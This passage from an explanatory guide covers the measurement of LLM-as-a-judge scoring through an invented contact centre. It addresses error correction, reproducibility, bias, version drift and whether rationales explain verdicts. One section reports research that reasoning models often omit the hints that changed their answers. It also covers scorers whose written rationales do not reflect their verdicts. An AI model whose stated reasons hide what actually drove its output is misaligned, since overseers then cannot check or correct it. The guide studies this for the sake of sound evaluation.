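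Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples even the unweighted version is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, if the labelled items come from the same population as the rest and the scorer isn't perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (about 40 to 50 per pair) as labels. The weighted method produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

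That difference is large, but 45 human votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points. The scorers in that test were poor, with a J as low as 0.14, and the better method succeeded mostly by not relying on them.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a scorer is worth in human labels:

effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / total))

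Here *r* is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the supervisor's. In the contact centre r² is about 0.385, so her 200 labels combined with the scorer's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 320 labels would alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method becomes worth the effort at an r² of roughly 0.4, where it multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and that the scorer is not worth using below 0.2.

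A gain from 200 to 320 is useful but modest. If the supervisors had drawn the 200 conversations they used to grade each month at random and graded them consistently, they would have known the centre's overall pass rate to within 6.8 points. With the same 50 hours of grading plus 10,000 AI verdicts, they now know it to within 5.4 points.

None of these methods corrects the supervisor's own mistakes, which stay in the corrected rate.

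### Old labels

Prediction-powered inference depends on fresh labels. Suppose the manager measures the six-point gap in January, when the true rate is 60%, and reuses it in March to save money. The true rate is now 80%, so the dashboard shows 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 78%, and subtracting January's six points gives 72%. The weighted version is even further off, at about 68%, because it relies on January's grades. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%.

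Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because the average gap changes whenever the share of good work changes, while sensitivity and specificity may stay the same. They point out that labels are expensive, so organisations tend to collect them once and keep using them as new work arrives.

Rogan–Gladen also fails if the error rates themselves change. When specificity falls to 0.6 and the dashboard rises to 70%, the correction with the old rates gives 66.7%, so the manager sees an improvement of nearly seven points that didn't happen. With fresh random labels every month, prediction-powered inference corrects for both kinds of change. With old labels, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, but only while the scorer's error rates stay the same.

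Arawjo recommends drawing the labelled items at random within each group the organisation wants to compare, preferably at least 30 per group and never fewer than 15. Arawjo also advises against reusing items that the organisation used to adjust the scorer's instructions. Someone who has rewritten a rubric until the scorer agrees with the supervisor on 50 conversations will find very few errors in those 50.

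### A scorer that is harsher on one side

Most KPIs involve a comparison. If the scorer is biased towards one side, a large number of scores will make a false difference look certain.

Arawjo built an example with simulated scores. A student rewrites the instructions of an interview coach to make its written feedback plainer and shorter. The true improvement is 1.5 points out of 25, but the AI scorer gives long answers higher marks, and on 60 practice sessions it shows almost no difference (−0.08). The usual check does not reveal the error, because the scorer's marks agree closely with the student's own (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Prediction-powered inference with 15 labelled sessions for each version estimates the improvement at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

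High agreement does not, in general, prevent false positives. In Arawjo's wider simulations, at a kappa of 0.81, tests comparing equally good groups produced a "significant" difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Correction adds noise to comparisons too, because every error rate it uses is an estimate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini-3-Flash as the scorer, the raw rates never produced the right order, while the corrected rates did in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates were right in 86 splits and the corrected rates in 46. When the researchers used 40% of the data for calibration instead of 10%, the corrected rates were right in 75 splits and the raw rates in 61.

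### Borrowed error rates

A company that has paid for labels on its current chatbot would rather not pay again for every possible replacement. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to let it reuse the labels it has, since sensitivity and specificity look like properties of the scorer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction using sensitivity and specificity measured on one system and applied to another.

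Two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler removed the final answer from each response and asked an AI scorer whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct choice. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler knew the true accuracy of both models. Qwen represented the existing system, for which the company already had labels, and Gemma represented the challenger.

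On the biology questions, Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. These are the results with Mistral Large as the scorer. The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.8% | 76.6% | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | 82.6% | 69.9% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 57.7% | 24.4% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
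| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.7% | 57.5% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 65.8% | 80.7% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the worse model higher, and correcting them with borrowed error rates more than doubled the mistake. A second scorer, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same wrong ranking, with a corrected difference of −21.8 points and an interval that again excluded zero. A company that trusted either result would have rejected the better model.

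The cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the formula counted the correct answers that Mistral Large had failed as wrong. It then divided by Qwen's J, about 0.38, which multiplied the error by 2.6.

The algebra is simple when two systems share the same error rates:

corrected difference = reported difference / J

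So a shared correction can widen a difference but never reverse it. For the same reason, applying one pair of error rates to all 50 advisers in the contact centre would widen the gaps on the leaderboard without changing anyone's rank.

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, the scorer had a J of 0.09, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

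Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a comparison. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics (73.8% and 73.5%), yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

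Errors can also cancel by luck when two models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores for both models were roughly 70%. Their true accuracy was about 33% and 31%, but the reported difference between them was almost exactly right.

One weakness of the experiment is that the scorer judged the reasoning, while the answer key recorded only the final choice. If Gemma sometimes reached the right choice through weak reasoning, some of the scorer's "errors" were fair criticism. Fiedler also used only two small models and one benchmark. The size of the effect may therefore differ in other settings, but the mechanism applies there too because it follows from the formula.

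### Two teams with different work

Suppose the contact centre has a technical team and a billing team, each with 25 advisers and 5,000 conversations a month. The technical team handles 70% of its conversations well and the billing team 74%. The manager has measured the scorer only on the technical team's conversations, where sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. On billing conversations, sensitivity is 0.8 because the scorer marks some correct refund refusals as unhelpful service.

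The technical team's reported rate is 72%, and the billing team's is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 67%. If the manager corrects both using the scorer's error rates for the technical team, she gets 70% and 61.7%. The billing team, which is actually better, appears to be more than eight points behind. With 200 labels from the technical team, the interval for this difference runs from about −12 to −5 points.

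To avoid this, she needs a random calibration sample from each team. With 200 labels per team, weighted prediction-powered inference would put the billing team's lead between −3 and +11 points. She still couldn't tell which team is better, but she wouldn't pick the wrong one. To establish that the billing team is ahead, she would need about 700 labels from each team, or about 350 hours of the supervisor's time.

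## Does the same work get the same score next time?

The manager can correct a pass rate with old error rates only while the scorer behaves as it did when she measured those rates. If she scored September's conversations again in October, some verdicts would change even though the transcripts were the same. Reproducibility is the degree to which unchanged work gets the same score again.

Four things can change the score of unchanged work. The model may give a different score on a second run. Its score may depend on something unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers or the length of one. Someone may reword the rubric, or the supplier may replace the model behind the scorer. Run-to-run differences mostly average out over 10,000 conversations, but a new rubric or a new model can move every score in the same direction, which averaging doesn't remove.

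### Scoring the same conversation twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likeliest token, so the same transcript and rubric should produce the same verdict every time, but in practice they often don't.

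Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a technical article from an AI company, explains why a model can respond differently to the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The verdict on a conversation can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

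The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. An organisation that runs its own open model can apply this fix, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to do so.

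When a scorer reasons in writing before it gives a score, its reasoning can vary from one run to the next and change the score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair. About three pairs in ten got the same verdict all 50 times, but for almost as many, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the majority. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

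Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so choosing between them was harder than usual. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance.

Marks on a scale also vary when the same work is scored again. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had an AI scorer mark each of 312 outputs three times. The outputs were eight versions of each of 39 tables. All three marks matched for 68.6% of the outputs, but others differed by as much as 25 points. The top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables. The eight versions were probably close in quality, so even a little noise could reorder them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all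 three runs for 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Consistency was better on summaries and with newer, larger models.

None of these percentages will be right for the contact centre's own scorer. The manager can find the right figure by having it score the same 200 conversations twice, without the supervisor grading anything.

Variation between runs has little effect on the centre's average, but it can decide whether an adviser earns her bonus. Suppose that of an adviser's 200 conversations, 140 always pass, 20 always fail and 40 are equally likely to pass or fail on each run. She will average 160 passes, exactly enough for the bonus, but any one run will give her between about 154 and 166, and she will earn the bonus about 56% of the time. If all 50 advisers have 40 such conversations, the centre's pass rate will vary by only about 0.4 percentage points either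 way.

### How far apart do two scores have to be?

Suppose the scorer gives each conversation a mark out of 100, and the marks have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 points. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from repeatable differences between conversations rather than from chance. If scoring a sample twice shows a reliability of 0.8, then:

standard error of measurement = spread × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.2 ≈ 4.5 points

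The 4.5 points are the typical distance between a single mark and that conversation's average over many runs. When the manager compares two conversations, both marks contain this error, so the typical error in the difference is 4.5 × √2 ≈ 6.3 points. The marks have to differ by about 12 points (1.96 × 6.3) before she can tell them apart with the usual 95% confidence. Conversations marked 78 and 70 could easily rank in the opposite order on a second run.

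Averages are much steadier. If she has the scorer mark the same 50 conversations again, the random error in their average is only 4.5 / √50 ≈ 0.6 points. But if an update has made the scorer three points harsher on everything, the average falls by three points whether she marks 50 conversations or 10,000. So re-scoring 50 old conversations can reveal a shift that she would never notice in individual marks. (They have to be the same 50. The average of a fresh sample also varies because the conversations are different.)

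Reliability depends on how much the quality of the work varies, as well as on the scorer. If the manager uses this scorer on a team whose marks have a spread of only 6 points, the error is still 4.5 points, but reliability drops to 1 − 20/36 ≈ 0.44. A demonstration on calls of very mixed quality inflates reliability, just as it inflates correlation, so the manager should ask a supplier for the standard error in points rather than the reliability.

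Published reliabilities for single marks are mostly below 0.8. Yagubyan found 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 20 solutions to a spacecraft problem five times each, with a reliability of 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five. A standard formula predicts that improvement:

reliability of *k* runs = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

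where *r* is the reliability of a single run. Five runs would raise the contact centre's 0.8 to 0.95 and reduce the difference she needs from 12 points to about 5.5. They would also mean 50,000 scorings a month, so it may be more sensible to repeat only the conversations close to the pass mark.

Even average scores can be too noisy to rank models that perform similarly. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for the German public sector, scored samples of 200 items ten times each. The 95% intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper advises reading the ranking as broad tiers.

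### Would a jury of scorers help?

If a scorer's errors are independent from run to run, taking a majority vote can reduce wrong verdicts as well as inconsistent ones. For example, a scorer that judges 80% of conversations correctly in a single run would judge about 94% correctly by a majority of five votes.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the errors are far from independent, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In the formula they used, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the five-vote jury's accuracy from 94% to about 81%. The contact centre would pay five times as much as for a single vote, and the jury would judge only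 about one more conversation in a hundred correctly.

With the smallest Qwen3 model, juries of one, three and five votes were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. This is an imperfect example, because a jury of independent voters gets less accurate as it grows if each voter is wrong more often than right. But across the same-model juries, predictions that assumed independence missed the actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 points, and including the correlation between votes cut that error to less than one point. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

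Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs makes the result more consistent. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time on average. However, this only recovers the scorer's usual verdict, which can be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also let pairs of models debate. When the smallest model debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the last. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't count how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from unreadable verdicts in the first round. An organisation that wants to interpret its scores later needs to keep the scorer's raw output as well as the scores.

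### Consistent and wrong

A scorer can give the same results every time without being accurate. For example, one that passes every conversation unread is perfectly reproducible. This is easy to overlook when a supplier quotes an impressive reliability figure.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined statistics borrowed from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school exams. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. It appeals to people evaluating AI scorers because it requires no reference labels. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, so that the correct verdicts were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a ten-point checklist. On the 180 answers for which the software could read all the verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the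 correct ones. Treating KR-20 as the scorer's reliability would therefore have given a flawless scorer the same poor rating of 0.52.

KR-20 mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another. In Zhu's simulations, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 even though the scorer's error rate stayed at 4.72%. Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. Claude was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejecting 0.1% of those that were there. A few badly worded or difficult checklist lines accounted for many of the errors.

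In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues used a null test, in which the scorer compares two identical answers and should declare a tie. They gave 102 such pairs to two Qwen models under two sets of instructions and found no false preference. When one answer really was better, the models picked it 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% of the time with strict instructions. The null test can't detect this weakness, since a scorer that always declares a tie would pass it.

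A scorer can also do well overall but badly on one kind of task. In a further test with another model on 485 tasks, the scorer passed both checks overall. Yet under the strict instructions, it chose the answer the benchmark labelled as better in only 58 of the 154 tasks about following precise instructions. A manager who wants to know whether advisers follow the refund policy to the letter should test her scorer on that specific task. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separately measures how often a model repeats its own score and how well the score matches human ratings.

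### Order, length and layout

Position bias is a repeatable error. A scorer that always favors the first answer will give the same verdict on every run if the order stays the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that high consistency between runs often masked severe position bias.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest Qwen3 model. MiniMax-M2.7 was much more accurate but still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. To study the cause of such changes, Usami and colleagues showed models 60 pairs of equally good answers in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same answer both times in the other two. Qwen2.5-14B chose by position in 32 pairs and by answer in 27. Users of pairwise grading can guard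 against this by running each pair in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer wins twice.

The contact centre's scorer reads one conversation at a time, so length is a bigger concern than order. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Norman and colleagues measured a bias towards long answers below 0.011 in all 21 models, whereas studies from 2023 had reported effects of 20% to 40%. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The two studies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The manager can check her own scorer by adding a polite, empty paragraph to 50 archived conversations and scoring them again. Given the error calculated earlier, a change of more than about 1.8 points in the average score is unlikely to be chance.

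Material attached to the work can also change its score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had language models mark machine-learning research proposals, sometimes with a list of defects attached. Even when the list belonged to a different proposal, it lowered the marks of sound proposals, by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 with its successor. A contact-centre scorer that reads complaint notes alongside the transcript could similarly give a good call a lower mark if someone files a note under the wrong customer.

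### Rewording the rubric

Yagubyan wrote two versions of the same instruction, one starting with "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for a fair and unbiased evaluator. Changing the wording altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority was taken over 20 runs.

Deliberate changes to the instructions have larger effects. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a Gemini model to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower mark when undecided. On a scale from 0 to 1, average marks for the helpfulness of chatbot answers fell by 0.15, and overall marks for summaries fell by 0.23. Only about a quarter of the summaries kept the same overall mark. If a colleague adds a line like that in June, the dashboard will show a drop in service quality even if the service hasn't changed.

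Stricter wording doesn't necessarily make an AI scorer better at telling answers apart. In an early experiment by Usami and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B chose a winner in 26% of comparisons between equally good answers. A strict instruction reduced that to zero, but it also reduced how often the model spotted a slightly better answer from 94% to 50%, because the model declared ties instead.

Zhu proposes measuring how much an instruction's wording affects scores by scoring the same work under several paraphrases of that instruction. This works even for a scorer that always gives the same score under fixed wording, where repeated runs would show no variation. Three paraphrases are probably too few, because in simulations of such a scorer, the estimate of its dependability averaged 0.865 but mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in single studies.

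### When the supplier replaces the model

Usami and colleagues treat a scorer as the combination of the model, the prompt template, the rubric, the decoding settings, the software that reads the verdict, and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new scorer, which the organisation has to check again. A supplier's upgrade is the biggest such change, and the customer may not hear about it.

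Upgrades don't reliably make a scorer more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 on four data sets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, the only statistically robust gain from any step in either family. On the pairwise tests, successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points. The tests could have missed small improvements, but an organisation that upgrades gets a different scorer that may be no more accurate.

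New versions of a model are not always stricter than old ones, though people often assume they are. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models mark the same research proposals. They measured how far the marks shifted, in standard deviations, and looked at which proposals reached the top 30%.

| Change of version | Shift in average mark | Top 30% that changed | Part of that beyond run-to-run noise |
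|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. It still listed defects and wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so anyone reading only the rationales would have noticed nothing wrong. The model could still distinguish good code from bad, and its scoring of the proposals partly recovered when the researchers paraphrased the instruction.

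Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered marks by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on a larger set. If the contact centre's marks follow a bell curve and 76% of conversations pass, a shift of 0.45 would reduce the pass rate to about 60%, and a shift of 0.73 would reduce it to 49%, even though the advisers' work had not changed.

### Joining two versions

To continue the series of scores across an upgrade, the manager needs both versions to score the same set of archived conversations while the old version is still available. About 200 conversations is a sensible number, and she should run each version on them twice to learn how much of the difference between versions is ordinary noise.

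Zhang and Yang propose a sequence of checks for such an overlap. If the new version gives more than half of the items the same mark, or barely separates good work from bad, the organisation shouldn't use it. If the two versions rank the items more differently than two runs of the same version do, the organisation should re-score its old work with the new version or keep using the old version. Converting scores between versions is enough only if the overall level of the scores has changed but the ranking hasn't.

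The simplest conversion is to add a constant. If the 200 archived conversations average 70 under the old version and 65.5 under the new one, the manager adds 4.5 points to each new mark and continues the old series. With a standard error of 4.5 for single marks, the difference between the averages could be off by about 0.9 points either way by chance. If she reports only passes and fails, she can instead move the pass mark until the new version passes the same share of the archive as the old one did.

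Adding a constant to every score can't correct for every model change. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43, so no single adjustment would suit both. A conversion that corrects the average can also leave individual marks wrong. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual marks moved. With the two GPT versions, a more flexible conversion reduced disagreement about which proposals cleared the cut-off from 33% to 19%. The manager can use a converted series for the centre's average, but she shouldn't base a bonus on a fall in one adviser's converted rate between September and October.

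The archive also has to resemble ordinary work. Zhang and Yang found that specially selected test items understated the shift for GPT-5.5 and overstated it for Gemma 4. The supervisor should also grade some of the archived conversations, because the overlap alone shows only that the versions differ. If the old version was too lenient, the conversion carries that leniency into the new series.

If an update is unannounced, the manager cannot plan an overlap. Li proposes having the current scorer repeatedly re-mark a fixed archive of work that people have already graded. The archived work and the human grades never change, so a lasting change in the gap between scores and grades must come from the scorer. In simulated streams built from real scores, re-marking an archive of 200 items detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries.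 The switch moved average marks by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 50 items, re-marked less often, the method detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs.

Repeated checking increases the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a method that resembles betting, in which a notional stake grows when the archive's scores move away from their starting level. If the scorer hasn't changed, the stake won't grow on average. The method keeps a separate stake for each direction of change in each of five criteria, and raises an alarm when any of the ten has grown a hundredfold. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often anyone checks. In the tests, the false-alarm rate was 3%.

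If the contact centre's dashboard falls from 76% to 70% and the pass rate on the archive hasn't moved, the manager should look at what the advisers are doing, or at whether the month's conversations were harder. If the pass rate on the archive has also fallen by six points, she should ring the supplier.

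## Can the score be explained and challenged?

Suppose an adviser in the invented contact centre ends the month with 158 passes, two short of the bonus. She opens one of her 42 failed conversations. She had reset the line after a customer's broadband dropped, and the customer then typed an angry remark about the long wait and left the chat. The AI scorer's rationale is "The adviser did not confirm that the fix worked." She wants to know why the conversation failed and whether she can contest it.

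The manager could answer the adviser in three ways. She could show her the rubric, which is the same for all 10,000 conversations. She could point to the rationale, which is about this conversation. Or she could find out what in the transcript caused the model to write "fail".

People use "explanation" for the rubric, the rationale and the cause of the verdict, but these can differ. The rubric sets out what the company asked for, which a language model may not follow. The model writes the rationale to go with its verdict, and even a sensible rationale may have had no influence on that verdict. The adviser would need to know the cause to learn what would have changed the result, but neither she nor the manager can see it on the screen.

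### A good reason that isn't the real one

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many reasons people have given for marks. When a model must justify a fail, it can nearly always find a fault in the transcript, because few real conversations are faultless. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering mention what influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than grading work,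 so the percentages may not carry over to a current AI scorer.

Mistral Small 3.2, described earlier, wrote a specific rationale for each research proposal but gave nearly all of them the same mark. The different defects it cited can't have produced those marks.

A faithful rationale can still be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report by an AI engineer, describes a scorer that praised a program's error handling as defensive when the program was silently discarding every error. That rationale may well have been the real reason for the score, and it was useful because any experienced programmer who read it could see the mistake. When a rationale is unfaithful, a reader can check every word of it and still not know why the work got its score.

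### Changing the feature and scoring again

The manager can test a rationale by changing the feature it names. Here she adds an exchange in which the adviser asks whether the connection is back and the customer says yes. If the missing confirmation caused the fail, the edited conversation should pass.

Verdicts on the same transcript can vary, so she scores each version ten times. She also makes a comparison version with an added exchange of the same length that has nothing to do with the rubric, in case any extra politeness helps. Then she tries the original without the customer's angry remark. Suppose she gets these results:

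| Version of the conversation | Passes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 |
| With a confirmation that the fix worked | 2 |
| With an unrelated exchange of the same length | 1 |
| Without the customer's angry remark | 9 |

The shortcoming cited in the rationale was real, but the verdict depended on the customer's anger about the wait. The adviser doesn't control the wait, so she has good grounds for an appeal.

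The test can mislead when a conversation has two faults and either one is enough for a fail. Fixing only one leaves the verdict unchanged, even if the rationale was accurate about that fault. So if no single edit changes the verdict, the manager should try several edits together.

One conversation is also little evidence about the scorer in general. To find out whether "did not confirm" is usually the real reason, she could take 50 conversations that failed with that rationale, add a confirmation to each and count the passes. If 40 now pass, she can coach advisers to confirm, but if only five do, that coaching would be a waste of time.

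In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use similar edits to check a whole scoring system. They have a language model damage pieces of work and count how often the damaged version scores lower than the original. They also make changes that shouldn't affect quality, such as rephrasing and reordering, and measure how far the scores move. A scorer needs to do well on both checks, which show whether its scores respond to quality in general. They don't show whether the rationale given for a particular score is the true one. Testing that requires an edit that matches the stated reason.

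### Asking for the reason before the score

If the scorer has to give the number before the rationale, the rationale can't have influenced the number. Wahi calls such rationales confabulated, but the report includes no test of that claim.

Wahi tested whether requiring the rationale before the score changes the scores. An AI scorer rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference labels. With the original rubric, 46.3% of the ratings matched the labels exactly. Wahi then rewrote the rubric four times, tightening definitions, limiting the marks for code with known defects, and adding verification steps. None of the rewrites improved on the original, and agreement was 42.6% after the last one. In the final round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and only required the rationale to come before the score. Exact agreement rose to 51.9%, and the mean absolute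 error fell from 0.72 points to 0.57.

In directories, that is a rise from 23 matches to 28. The original rubric had 25, so the gain over it is only three. Even if the new order added five matches and lost none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

The labels are a bigger problem, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. Wahi's team then tuned a model until its marks were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. So for most of the benchmark, the experiment shows that the scorer's marks came closer to those of another model, which may make some of the same mistakes. Wahi acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

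Better agreement wouldn't prove that the rationales had become faithful either. When the model writes the reason first, the reason can affect the score, but the tidy layout of the code could still determine the score, with the reason written to fit. To show that the rationale is faithful, evaluators would need to make the kind of edit described above, repairing the defect named in the rationale and checking whether the score goes up.

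Still, asking for the reason first takes almost no extra effort, so the contact-centre manager might as well do it and check on her own calibration sample whether agreement improves.

### Scores made of named parts

Another approach is to build the score from parts whose effect on the total is known, as in the weighted sales rubric described earlier. Anyone can see how many points a salesbot lost for inaccurate claims about products and prices, and how little the formula deducts for them, which is a good reason to challenge the formula.

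In the sales rubric, people chose the weights. AutoMetrics derives them from human ratings, and needs fewer than 100. A language model first proposes criteria for the task, and the software adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing measures. A regression then keeps the few that best predict the human ratings and gives each a weight:

total = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Each *z* is how far the work scores above or below average on one part, in standard deviations, and each *w* is that part's weight. For product descriptions in an online shop, the system ended up with five parts with relative weights between 14.9% and 26.3%. They included tone, search-engine optimisation and the avoidance of prohibited content.

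This shows exactly what produced the total, because the total is just the sum of its parts. But the score for each part still has to be explained. Many of the parts are AI scorers, and two of the five for product descriptions were general scorers with no single named criterion. If one of these gives a low mark, its rationale may be as unfaithful as any other. A part with a narrow criterion is at least easier to test, since there are fewer things to edit.

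The weights also reflect what the raters liked. Two of the parts for product descriptions reward text that doesn't mention the product's weaknesses. That may suit the shop, but a customer would probably weight those parts differently.

A score that is easy to break into its parts can still agree poorly with human raters. Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the scorer and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the model Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics did better than every alternative they tested on all five tasks, though the values were modest, from 0.145 to 0.382. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on travel plans, which is no better than chance, while an ordinary AI scorer with a single prompt reached 0.199, though the margins of error on that task were wide.

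### What can a scored person demand?

The manager in the example was willing to investigate, but many people whose work an AI system scores can't ask for an investigation because they don't know about the score. An opinion article in the Observer describes software that combines monitoring data into a single performance score, which employers use, often invisibly, in decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal.

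In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in practice in *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had scored him automatically and found his credit too weak. The duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet rather than the phone company.

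The court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

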